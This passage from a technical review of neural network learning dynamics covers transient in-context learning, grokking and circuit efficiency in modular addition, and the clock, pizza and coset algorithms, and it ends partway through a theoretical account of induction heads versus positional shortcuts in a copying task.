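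Other groups have since reproduced the decline on Omniglot. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* reports it, as does *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026), which used four seeds and 40 million steps. Kapl and colleagues also trained a network that applied the same four layers three times, and another that grew from four layers to twelve by duplicating them. Both kept more of their in-context learning than an ordinary twelve-layer network and had lower in-weights accuracy.

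The grown network behaved much like an ordinary four-layer one. This suggests that shallow networks keep more in-context learning than deep ones, although Singh and colleagues found no clear effect of depth. A description of the regime may therefore need to include both the number of layers and how the network reached that depth.

### Signs of competition

L2 regularization, like weight decay, penalizes large weights. A moderate amount stopped the decline in in-context learning for as long as the researchers trained the model. In-weights accuracy rose and then fell instead, reversing the usual pattern. Singh and colleagues infer that the in-context circuit needs smaller weights than the in-weights one. But when the penalty's coefficient exceeded 0.0001, in-context learning declined again and in-weights accuracy stayed at zero.

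The effect also depended on where the researchers applied the penalty. Applying it only to the MLPs or only to the image encoder slowed the decline, but applying it only to the attention layers did not stop it. This fits other evidence that transformers store learned associations mainly in their MLPs.

Singh and colleagues suspected that the two methods compete for room in the residual stream. Longer vectors provide more room, and they did make in-context learning last longer. The researchers also trained some networks on tasks that required using the context and others on tasks that required stored labels. Longer vectors consistently helped the networks that had to store labels, but not those that had to use the context. Easier storage alone should therefore have made in-context learning fade sooner in networks with longer vectors. The fact that it lasted longer supports the idea of competition,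 but does not identify the circuits involved.

### The strategy that replaces in-context learning

Networks that had supposedly switched to stored labels still did poorly on the in-weights test. The 2023 paper attributed this to the unfamiliar form of the test sequences. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) traced it more specifically to the networks' final strategy, which works only if the correct label is somewhere in the context.

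The network was small enough to analyze part by part, with two attention layers and no MLPs. The data consisted of images of 12,800 characters. Each context contained only two labeled images, one of which always showed the same character as the query. A separate network, trained beforehand on photographs, turned the images into vectors.

Four test sets separated the possible strategies. Suppose that in training, character X always had label 7, Y had label 12 and Z had label 30. The query is X, and the table shows the answer each strategy would give:

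| Test | Context | Copy from the matching image | Stored label alone | Stored label, if present in the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | 7 | no basis for a choice |
| In-weights | Y 12, Z 30 | no match | 7 | no basis for a choice |
| Hybrid | Y 7, Z 30 | no match | 7 | 7 |
| Flipped labels | X 12, Y 7 | 12 | 7 | 7 |

On the hybrid test, the correct label appears in the context but is paired with the wrong image. A network that passes this test and fails the in-weights test must be using the strategy in the last column, which Singh and colleagues call *context-constrained in-weights learning*. The network has stored which label goes with which character, but it can only choose among the labels in the context.

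The flipped-label test shows which strategy dominates when both are present. An accuracy of 100% means the network always follows the context, and 0% means it always follows the stored association.

In-context learning dominated first. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network could use either the context or the labels stored in its weights, and on the flipped-label test it shifted from following the context to following the stored labels. By the end, it scored 98.7% on the hybrid test and almost 0% on the flipped-label test. On the in-weights test, it reached only 0.08% even in a run sixteen times as long, which is above the chance level of 0.008% but still means it got nearly every label wrong.

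The larger networks of 2023 probably used the hybrid strategy too, at least in part. In an appendix to the 2023 work, networks trained on preprocessed images did better when the correct label appeared beside a wrong image than when it was absent. But the balance may differ in networks with MLPs. When Singh and colleagues added MLPs to the two-layer network and trained it on fewer characters and drawings, it could recall considerably more labels without help from the context.

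### One layer changes and the other stays

In this network, in-context learning uses an induction head. First-layer heads attend from each label to the image just before it, and second-layer heads then copy the label whose image matches the query. The hybrid strategy works in much the same way:

1. At each label's position, first-layer heads attend to the label itself.
2. At the query, second-layer heads look for the label that went with this character in training, whatever image now stands beside it.
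3. They copy that label to the output.

Only the first layer's attention clearly changes. Singh and colleagues think that in the hybrid strategy, the first layer converts each label into something like a typical image of its character. The second layer could then compare that image with the query as before. The researchers could not verify this directly, but several experiments support the idea that the second layer keeps its function.

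First, they confirmed that second-layer heads copy labels. They kept one head active at a time and set by hand how much it attended to each label. The more the head attended to the correct label, the more often the network output that label.

Next, they took the first layer from each earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and joined it to the second layer and output step from the end of the same training run, when the network followed the hybrid strategy. Except at checkpoints from before any circuit had formed, the combined network behaved almost exactly as the original had at that checkpoint. It even learned in context when the first layer came from the middle of training, so the second layer from the end of training could evidently still do its part of in-context learning.

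They also did the reverse, keeping the first layer from one checkpoint and taking the second layer from later ones. The network still behaved as it had at the first layer's checkpoint. Together, these results are strong evidence that the switch happened in the first layer, because the researchers swapped weights instead of relying on attention patterns.

A one-layer network learned the hybrid strategy just as well, yet the two-layer network depended heavily on both its layers. When Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, accuracy on the hybrid test fell from 98.7% to 57.5%, close to the chance level of 50%. Removing the first layer's contribution to what the second layer copies had a similar effect. This dependence makes sense if the two strategies share a second layer, whereas a strategy designed from scratch would hardly need it.

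### How the strategies help and compete

The network does not need to pass through in-context learning to reach the hybrid strategy it ends up using. When Singh and colleagues prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous position throughout training, in-context learning never appeared, and the hybrid strategy formed on nearly the same schedule. So in-context learning must appear for some other reason.

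Another guess is that the initial weights happen to be close to an in-context solution. The researchers identified three first-layer heads that in-context learning depended on, then retrained the network from the same initial weights with those heads switched off. In-context learning still appeared, slightly later and using other heads, so it does not require favorable initial weights in those three.

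They propose that the hybrid strategy helps in-context learning to form. As in the Markov chain networks, an induction head needs two parts, and neither is much use alone. If the network is already learning to match and copy labels for the hybrid strategy, it doesn't have to learn the second-layer part separately.

To test this, they trained a network on data with new labels for every sequence, so stored labels were useless and only in-context learning could work. The loss still stayed on a plateau for a long time. When the researchers gave the network the final second-layer weights from the original run and kept them fixed, in-context learning formed quickly.

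That second layer had once been part of an in-context circuit, so it might have retained useful traces of it. Singh and colleagues therefore took second layers from different points in the training of another network, which they had trained only on sequences like those of the hybrid test. Copying from a matching image is impossible in those sequences, so this network had never learned in context. Its second layer still enabled in-context learning when taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Earlier versions were too undeveloped, and later ones had presumably become too specialized.

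The strategies also compete, because a first-layer head that attends to a label has less attention left for the image before it. To see how much this matters, the researchers switched the network trained only on hybrid sequences to ordinary bursty data. In-context learning appeared for a while and then faded if they switched early, but it never appeared if they switched after the hybrid strategy had fully formed.

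This may explain some of the effects Chan and colleagues found. With few characters or few drawings, a network can learn the hybrid strategy so quickly that in-context learning has no time to form. In the two-layer network, in-context learning was strong with 12,800 characters, weaker with 1,600, and absent with 1,600 characters and only five drawings of each.

### A small model of the race

Singh and colleagues summarized their explanation in a loss function with four vectors, each standing for part of a circuit. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ stands for the first layer's role in in-context learning, $\mathbf{d}$ for its role in the hybrid strategy, and $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ for the shared second layer. Each strategy is a product of three of them, $\mathbf{C}$ for in-context learning and $\mathbf{H}$ for the hybrid:

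$$\mathbf{C} = \mathbf{a}\otimes\mathbf{b}\otimes\mathbf{c}, \qquad \mathbf{H} = \mathbf{d}\otimes\mathbf{b}\otimes\mathbf{c}.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy fails if any of its parts is missing. If $\mathbf{C}^*$ and $\mathbf{H}^*$ are the products to be learned, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\lVert \mathbf{C}^* - \mathbf{C}\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert \mathbf{H}^* - \mathbf{H}\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert \mathbf{a}\otimes\mathbf{d}\rVert^2.$$

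Each feature of the formula represents one of the findings:

- The errors of the two strategies multiply each other, so either strategy alone can make the loss small.
- Both strategies use $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, so progress on one helps the other.
- The last term penalizes having $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ at the same time, which represents competition in the first layer.
- The constant $\mu$ is a small error that in-context learning can never remove.
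- The vector $\mathbf{d}$ has 160 entries and the others have 20, so the hybrid strategy takes longer to learn.

In simulations, $\mathbf{a}$ came close to its target first, then shrank back to zero as $\mathbf{d}$ approached its own target. The constant $\mu$ causes this reversal. Once in-context learning is nearly perfect, the loss is still about $\mu$ times the error of the hybrid strategy, so moving $\mathbf{d}$ closer to its target still lowers the loss. If $\mu = 0$, the loss is already close to zero and nothing pushes $\mathbf{d}$ toward its target. The last term then drives $\mathbf{d}$ to zero, and in-context learning persists.

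The model was built to show transience, so the fact that it does is not evidence for the explanation. But in the simulations, the hybrid strategy also briefly got worse just as in-context learning formed, which the researchers had not designed the model to show. They went back to the transformer's loss on the hybrid test and found the same brief worsening. The more useful result was the prediction that in-context learning would last if it had no permanent disadvantage.

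### Making in-context learning last

The context image and the query are usually different drawings of the same character, so in-context learning has to match two images that differ slightly. The hybrid strategy matches the query to a label, which is the same for every drawing of a character. Singh and colleagues removed in-context learning's disadvantage by making the relevant context image an exact copy of the query. Each character still had 20 drawings across the dataset, so storing labels was as hard as before.

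In the two-layer network, in-context learning appeared and stayed, and accuracy on the flipped-label test approached 100%. The researchers repeated the experiment with a twelve-layer network like those used in 2023 and saw no sign of decline. This evidence is weaker because in-context learning had not fully faded in the comparison run without copies either.

Bratulić and colleagues also found that exact copies made in-context learning stronger and more stable. A single copy in the context was enough, so a sequence did not need three images of the query's character. On datasets of everyday objects and textures, bursty sequences alone produced no in-context learning, but with exact copies it appeared in all three datasets they tried.

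The two groups explain the effect differently. Bratulić and colleagues think copies help in-context learning form by making matching so easy that the network can learn to attend to the previous position. Singh and colleagues think copies keep in-context learning from fading by removing its long-term disadvantage. Both may be right, since they explain different stages of training, the beginning and the end.

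Exact copies are not enough, though. In-context learning was weakest in the experiment where Chan and colleagues gave each character only one image, even though every matching context image was then an exact copy of the query. This is probably because the model can very easily store a label that belongs to a single image. In-context learning seems to do best when a character's images vary a lot across the training data and hardly at all within a sequence.

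It is less clear how far the shared-heads explanation extends. The two-layer network needed learned position vectors to learn in context, but larger networks did not. Wurgaft and colleagues found transience in the urn task with a one-layer transformer, which never forms induction heads, and Turnbull and Simon attribute transience in regression to a network that has not finished fitting its data. Sharing a second layer explains this case well, but transience in general must have one or more other causes.

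### What a single checkpoint can show

Suppose a researcher examines the two-layer network after 5 million sequences. Second-layer heads attend from the query to the correct label and copy it, and a flipped-label test confirms that the network follows the context. The researcher correctly concludes that the network classifies images with an induction head. After further training, the network relies on stored associations instead, but on ordinary sequences the same heads still attend to the correct label and copy it. Someone who looked only at the second layer on training data would not notice that the algorithm had changed.

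The choice of test also affects when the change becomes visible. In the 2023 experiments, a short run with 12,800 characters showed accuracy declining on the flipped-label test but not yet on the standard in-context test. The standard test uses labels that have no stored association with its characters, so it can show that a network can use the context even if it would normally rely on stored labels.

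The last checkpoint also does not always show which strategy a network will settle on. In a two-layer network with MLPs, trained on 12,800 characters with five drawings of each, in-context learning faded and later came back. Singh and colleagues concentrated on networks without MLPs partly because they could not tell what the final strategy would be in such cases.

Claims about recurrence therefore have to treat the length of training as part of the regime. In the sorting experiment, networks trained from different seeds ended with different algorithms. In the image experiment, two-layer networks trained from different seeds went through the same algorithms in the same order, but the initial weights changed the timing. Two such networks stopped at the same step could give opposite answers on the flipped-label test, and a researcher with only those checkpoints might conclude that the mechanism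 does not recur. Checkpoints saved throughout training would show that both networks go through the same sequence.

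## Modular arithmetic: memorized tables and several general solutions

In the earlier experiments, networks rarely saw the same sequence twice, so they could memorize tasks or labels but not whole sequences. In modular arithmetic, the entire problem fits in a small table, so a network can memorize the answers. Researchers have also analyzed in unusual detail how some networks generalize, and they disagree about whether those networks all learned the same algorithm.

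### Grokking

Addition modulo $p$ keeps only the remainder after division by $p$. A clock does this with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Researchers usually choose a prime $p$, and for $p = 113$ there are $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ possible pairs of numbers to add. They train a network on a random share of these pairs and test it on the rest. Each number is a separate token with no built-in meaning, so the network has to fill in the missing entries in a table of arbitrary symbols.

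In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers on tables for twelve operations. In one run, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps but took close to a million steps to do as well on the other half. The researchers named this delayed generalization *grokking*.

The delay depends on how much of the table the network trains on. For one operation, reordering five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training share was around 25 to 30%, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%, while the time needed to fit the training examples hardly changed. With larger shares, training and test accuracy rose closer together. On one complicated polynomial, the network never generalized in the training time allowed, even when it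 trained on 95% of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained networks on different fractions of the addition table modulo 113. Networks trained on 10 or 20% of the table memorized those entries and did not generalize within 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Those trained on 30 to 50% grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalized right away.

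These boundaries shift with the modulus, whether measured as a share of the table or as a number of examples. When Nanda and colleagues raised the modulus to 401, networks trained on 20% of the table generalized immediately, but those trained on 10% never did. That 10% is about 16,000 sums, more than the entire table for modulus 113.

Limited data can also produce grokking in other tasks. Two-layer networks that saw new sequences at every step learned to continue repeated patterns with no gap between training and test loss. Networks trained on only 512 sequences memorized those first and generalized later.

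### Adding with angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113 after grokking. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles:

1. The embedding turns each number $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$ is the *frequency*, which sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle.
2. The attention layer and the MLP combine the two inputs with the trigonometric identity $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and the matching one for the sine.
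3. The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. Such a score is a *logit*, and the network turns logits into probabilities.

For example, $5 + 4$ modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°. The angles for 5 and 4 are 257.1° and 205.7°, which add up to 462.9°. That is one full turn plus 102.9°, the angle for 2. At frequency 2, every angle doubles.

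| Possible answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the neighbors of the correct answer also score fairly high, and a second frequency separates them from it. With 113 numbers, a wrong answer can score even closer to the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any one of them from the logits greatly raised the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Networks trained from four other seeds learned the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies.

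Nanda and colleagues tracked the algorithm during training by measuring how well the network did with only these five frequencies and without them. The network had memorized the training data by about epoch 1,400, without using the five frequencies. The trigonometric circuit then grew for about 8,000 epochs while the test loss stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only after that, as weight decay removed what the network had memorized. The network therefore changed algorithms gradually, starting thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped.

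### When memorizing takes less weight

A network that has memorized its training data already gets every training example right, so it is not obvious why it should change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay, the second term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

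Here $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the weight norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Even at perfect accuracy, a network can lower its prediction loss by making the correct logits larger, but this normally requires larger weights. A circuit that produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm is more *efficient*, and weight decay favors it.

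Each extra training example means a network needs larger weights to memorize the data, because it has to store another answer. A circuit that can add already gets the new example right, so its weights don't need to grow. With very few examples, memorizing should be the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues call the dataset size at which the two are equally efficient the *critical dataset size*. Above it, weight decay favors the general circuit, and grokking occurs if that circuit is also slower to learn.

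They measured the weight norm needed to produce the same logits, separately for memorizing and generalizing networks. To get networks that could only memorize, they trained on random answers. To get networks that only generalized, they trained on large shares of the table and kept those whose logits almost entirely fit the trigonometric formula. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm and the generalizing ones did not. The norms for both kinds of network varied considerably between seeds.

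The theory also predicts that a network should stop generalizing if it continues training on too little data. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they got every sum right, then continued on only a subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to nearly zero, although the networks still got the subset right. The researchers call this *ungrokking*. As they had predicted, the strength of weight decay barely affected the size at which it happened. Most of the other operations they tested gave the same result.

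Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for the efficiency account. The network already got every example in the smaller dataset right, so forgetting in favor of new material cannot explain why it lost the general solution. If grokking were only a matter of finding that solution late, there would also be no reason for the network to lose it afterward.

In theory, a network trained near the critical dataset size can end up with either one of the two circuits or a mixture of both. The researchers trained 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six ended with middling test accuracy. Other networks' accuracy stayed middling for millions of epochs before they generalized completely, so some of the six might have done the same with more training.

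Varma and colleagues themselves call the critical size "an oversimplified concept." Within some range of dataset sizes, the algorithm a network uses depends on its training history as well as its current data. Retrained networks reached about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 sums, while a network trained from scratch reached that level with about 2,000. On small datasets, networks that started from the general solution also ended with lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so the randomly initialized networks had evidently not found the best solution available to them.

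Varma and colleagues consider the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, since the million-step example from Power and colleagues used none. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits, but more slowly. The explanation also conflicts somewhat with the results of Nanda and colleagues, whose networks never generalized from 30% of the table for $p = 53$ until the researchers made weight decay five times as strong. If the explanation is right, weaker weight decay should only have delayed generalization, but the runs may have been too short to tell.

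In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain the effect of dataset size without invoking separate circuits. They find that, plotted against weight norm, training loss is usually L-shaped and test loss U-shaped. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data but generalize only once its weights have shrunk to the right range. Liu and colleagues used this idea to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. Varma and colleagues regard the two accounts as compatible, since large initial weights could be one reason a general circuit is slow to take over.

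The efficiency account has held up fairly well. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gave it as an explanation of grokking and credited it with predicting ungrokking. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) cites later studies that also use a critical dataset size, and notes that grokking occurs in networks other than transformers.

### Clock and pizza

Above the critical size, networks can still add in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. Their standard one-layer transformer used the trigonometric algorithm, which they call the *clock*. When they fixed the attention so that it weighted every position equally, the network reached the same perfect accuracy with a different algorithm, the *pizza*.

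The clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs. Attention can do this because it multiplies the values by attention weights that also depend on the input. With fixed attention, the network can only add the two inputs before they reach the MLP, so the pizza algorithm starts from their average, the midpoint between two points on the circle.

In the example modulo 7, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies in the direction 231.4°. Doubling this gives 462.9°, the same total as before, so the answer is again 2. The numbers 0 and 2 also sum to 2, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 51.4°. In general, the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, and the regions closest to each line divide the circle into slices like a pizza.

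The two algorithms give different logits:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the center. It is 0.90 for 5 and 4 but 0.22 for 6 and 3, which also add up to 2 modulo 7. When two numbers lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the center and gives a weak signal. Pizza networks make up for this by combining several frequencies.

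This factor let Zhong and colleagues tell the algorithms apart. When they reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

They also trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and normal. Networks with strong attention mostly learned the clock, and those with weak attention mostly learned the pizza, with a clear boundary between the two. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. The training set stayed the same throughout, so the difference in algorithm came from the architecture alone. Some networks near the boundary may use the clock at some frequencies and the pizza at others.

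These two algorithms account for only some of the networks. Zhong and colleagues classified only networks whose number embeddings formed almost perfect circles, which included about 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12% of those with two to four layers. The cutoff was strict, but other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks computed their answers.

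### Different representations from different seeds

Modular addition is one example of a *group*, a set of elements with a well-behaved rule for combining any two of them. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* extends the trigonometric algorithm to every finite group. The network assigns each element a matrix, chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. Such an assignment $\rho$ is a *representation*. The logit for each possible answer $c$ is

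$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right),$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when $c$ is the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, and choosing a representation means choosing a frequency.

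The paper reports this algorithm in MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups, with four seeds each. It also compares 50 seeds on the reorderings of five objects, and these networks did not all learn the same representations. They most often learned two, usually the "sign", which records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Some networks learned others, or more than two. The paper presents this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

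The same experiment suggests that efficiency does not fully determine which general circuit a network learns, though it may determine whether the network memorizes or generalizes. Networks learned the standard representation more often than a closely related one that performs better for the same weight norm.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock, the pizza and earlier descriptions are all versions of one algorithm. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by the same divisor form a *coset*. Each of the two cosets in this example contains several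 numbers below 91, but only 10 is in both.

A prime modulus cannot be split up in this way. The researchers propose that networks use *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers on which a wave of a given frequency has similar values:

$$\{c - k_1 d,\ \ldots,\ c - d,\ c,\ c + d,\ \ldots,\ c + k_2 d\}.$$

For a prime modulus, the step $d$ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by the frequency modulo that prime, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ determine how far the set extends on each side. For $5 + 4$ modulo 7, the answers with positive scores at frequency 1 are 1, 2 and 3. At frequency 2, the step is 4, because $2 \times 4 = 8$, which is 1 modulo 7, and the answers with positive scores are 5, 2 and 6. Only the correct answer, 2, is in both sets.

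McCracken and colleagues tested this on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including clock and pizza versions, over many settings and moduli. They replaced first-layer neurons with simple waves of a single frequency, and accuracy usually did not drop. Later layers of transformers needed additional terms. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts, whether or not the modulus was prime. When the modulus was 66, networks tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

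The evidence is weaker for other groups, and McCracken and colleagues offer the extension to all groups as a conjecture. They rely on a 2024 study by Stander and colleagues, which found circuits built from cosets instead of the matrix algorithm in networks trained to compose permutations. Two teams have described different algorithms in the same kind of network, so at least one team's tests were not specific enough. Power and colleagues had already noticed in 2022 that the output weights of one such network formed clusters, each corresponding to a coset.

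Much of the disagreement about modular addition comes from the level of description:

| Level of description | Do networks that generalize agree? |
|---|---|
| The answers | Yes |
| The strategy of narrowing down the answer with several frequencies | Yes, in nearly all the networks McCracken and colleagues tested |
| How the network combines the two numbers | No, it depends on attention and width |
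| Which frequencies or representations it uses | No, they vary with the seed |

The abstract description is enough to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will learn, but predicting which sums the network will be least certain about requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza. The description fits both algorithms and excludes networks that have only memorized the table. It therefore captures the change from memorization to a general solution at the critical dataset size, but not the change from clock to pizza.

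MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. Adding another layer or a trainable embedding reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues cannot explain this difference, even at the abstract level.

### Many modular tasks in one network

The networks so far each learned a single operation. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, turned modular arithmetic into an in-context task with many operations. Each task is a pair of numbers $(a, b)$, and the answer for an input $(x, y)$ is

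$$z = ax + by \pmod{29}.$$

There are 841 such tasks. The network reads up to 32 examples from one of them, without being told $a$ and $b$, and predicts each $z$. The researchers varied the number of training tasks and the share of the 841 possible inputs that appeared in training. The experiment therefore varied both the dataset size that matters in grokking and the task diversity that matters in regression.

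Their six-layer transformers ended up in one of four conditions:

| | Small share of inputs | Large share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Few tasks | Solves training tasks on training inputs only | Also solves training tasks on new inputs |
| Many tasks | Solves new tasks, but only on training inputs | Solves new tasks on new inputs |

When the number of training tasks reached 256, networks began to solve new tasks, and their accuracy on the training tasks fell. From this, He and colleagues conclude that the network can no longer store all the tasks and has to work out each one from the examples. With exactly 256 tasks, the six-layer network's accuracy on new tasks rose and then fell during training, as in the image experiments, but this did not happen in shallower networks. The researchers attribute the decline to competition between circuits, but they infer this from the loss curves and did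 not isolate the circuits.

Networks that solved new tasks used two methods. *Ratio matching* works when the new input is a multiple of an earlier one. If the answer for $(1, 2)$ is 5, the answer for $(3, 6)$ is 15. *Modular regression* combines several examples. If the answer for $(0, 1)$ is 4, the network can write $(4, 9)$ as four times $(1, 2)$ plus $(0, 1)$ and get $4 \times 5 + 4 = 24$. Four-layer networks used ratio matching when they had few examples and modular regression when they had around ten. Two-layer networks kept using ratio matching and were less accurate. Depth and context length therefore affected the method even when there were enough tasks for networks to generalize.

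The threshold of 256 tasks depends on a carefully arranged training set. He and colleagues chose tasks in structured groups of four and included every task equally often in each batch, with the same inputs. When they mixed batches at random, the networks did not learn any tasks. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) keeps much of this arrangement in its study of how a network's uncertainty changes as it generalizes. Because the map of the four conditions shows the best of three seeds, with training stopped early, 256 is the number of tasks at which a network can generalize at some point in training. A typical network may need more tasks to keep that ability.

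## Copying and grammar: two rules that fit the same training data

In modular arithmetic, a network that had only memorized its training sums failed on the rest of the table, so an ordinary test was enough to detect the memorization. But when two rules give the same answer on every input of the kind that appears in training, we can find out which one a network has learned only with an out-of-distribution test. Researchers have studied this situation in a copying task and in two tasks based on English grammar, and in all three the makeup of the training data had a large effect on the outcome.

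### Copying by position or by content

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, designed a copying task simple enough to prove a theorem about. In each sequence, a special token called the trigger appears twice. The network has to predict the token after the second trigger, which is always the same as the token after the first. All the other tokens are random filler:

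$$\underbrace{z\;\cdots\;z}_{\ell_1}\;\; t\;\; o\;\; \underbrace{z\;\cdots\;z}_{\ell_2}\;\; t\;\; ?$$

Here $t$ is the trigger, $o$ is the token to copy, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the lengths of the two stretches of filler.

In the training data, both stretches in a sequence have the same length, $\ell$. The second trigger is then at position $T = 2\ell + 3$, and the token to copy is at position $\ell + 2 = (T+1)/2$, the middle of the sequence. A network can therefore get every training sequence right in two ways. An induction head finds the earlier trigger and copies the token that followed it. A *positional shortcut* copies the middle token and ignores the trigger.

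| Sequence | Second trigger | Token to copy | Induction head copies from | Shortcut copies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, $\ell_1 = \ell_2 = 3$ | position 9 | position 5 | position 5 | position 5 |
| Test, $\ell_1 = 1$, $\ell_2 = 5$ | position 9 | position 3 | position 3 | position 5 |

In the test sequence, position 5 holds a filler token, so the shortcut gives a wrong answer.

### The max-sum ratio

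Kawata and colleagues measure the variety of the training sequences with the *max-sum ratio*. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with filler length $\ell$, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell\; q_\ell/\ell}.$$

The ratio is 1 when every sequence has the same length, and it falls as the lengths become more varied. If $\ell$ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8, the shares cancel and

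$$R = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8} = \frac{0.333}{1.218} \approx 0.27.$$

Longer sequences lower the ratio even when the number of lengths stays the same. Six equally likely lengths from 10 to 15 give a ratio of only about 0.20, because their reciprocals are closer together. The ratio depends only on the training data, so it can help define a regime.

### The theorem

Suppose the vocabulary contains $N_{\text{trg}}$ different triggers and each sequence uses one of them. For unlimited training data, Kawata and colleagues prove that there are two bounds, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, which both shrink in proportion to $1/N_{\text{trg}}$:

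- If $R < \epsilon_1$, the trained network copies correctly for every combination of $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ that fits within the maximum length.
- If $R > \epsilon_2$, there are sequences with $\ell_1 \neq \ell_2$ on which it fails.

The theorem establishes how the bounds scale but not their values, and it doesn't cover the range between them. It therefore doesn't establish whether a ratio of 0.27 is low enough for, say, two triggers. A second version covers limited data, but the number of sequences it requires grows roughly as the fifth power of the vocabulary size.

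The proof applies to a very simplified network. It has one layer instead of the two an induction head normally needs, and its input includes the previous token, so half of the induction head is built in. Training consists of two large gradient steps from zero weights, the first on the matrix that determines what attention outputs and the second on the matrix that determines which tokens it attends to. Kawata and colleagues also assume that $\ell$ is at least 4, that the sequences are short relative to the vocabulary, and that the number of triggers grows more slowly than the cube root of the vocabulary size.

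"Generalizing" here means handling new filler lengths with the same triggers as in the training data. The theorem does not cover unfamiliar triggers, which an induction head in a language model could handle.

### Why training follows the stronger signal

With all weights at zero, attention spreads evenly, and each of the $T$ positions contributes a share of $1/T$. The token to copy is always somewhere in the context, so the first gradient step teaches the network to output the tokens it attends to. The second step then strengthens any connection that leads attention to the right place. There are two main kinds:

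1. A positional link connects the position of the second trigger to the middle position, for example 9 to 5. Each filler length needs its own link, with a strength of about $q_\ell/T$.
2. A trigger link connects a trigger to any position that comes right after the same trigger. It is the same for every filler length, so the contributions from all lengths add up. But each trigger needs its own link and appears in only $1/N_{\text{trg}}$ of the sequences.

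Since $T$ is roughly proportional to $\ell$, comparing the strongest positional link with a trigger link gives

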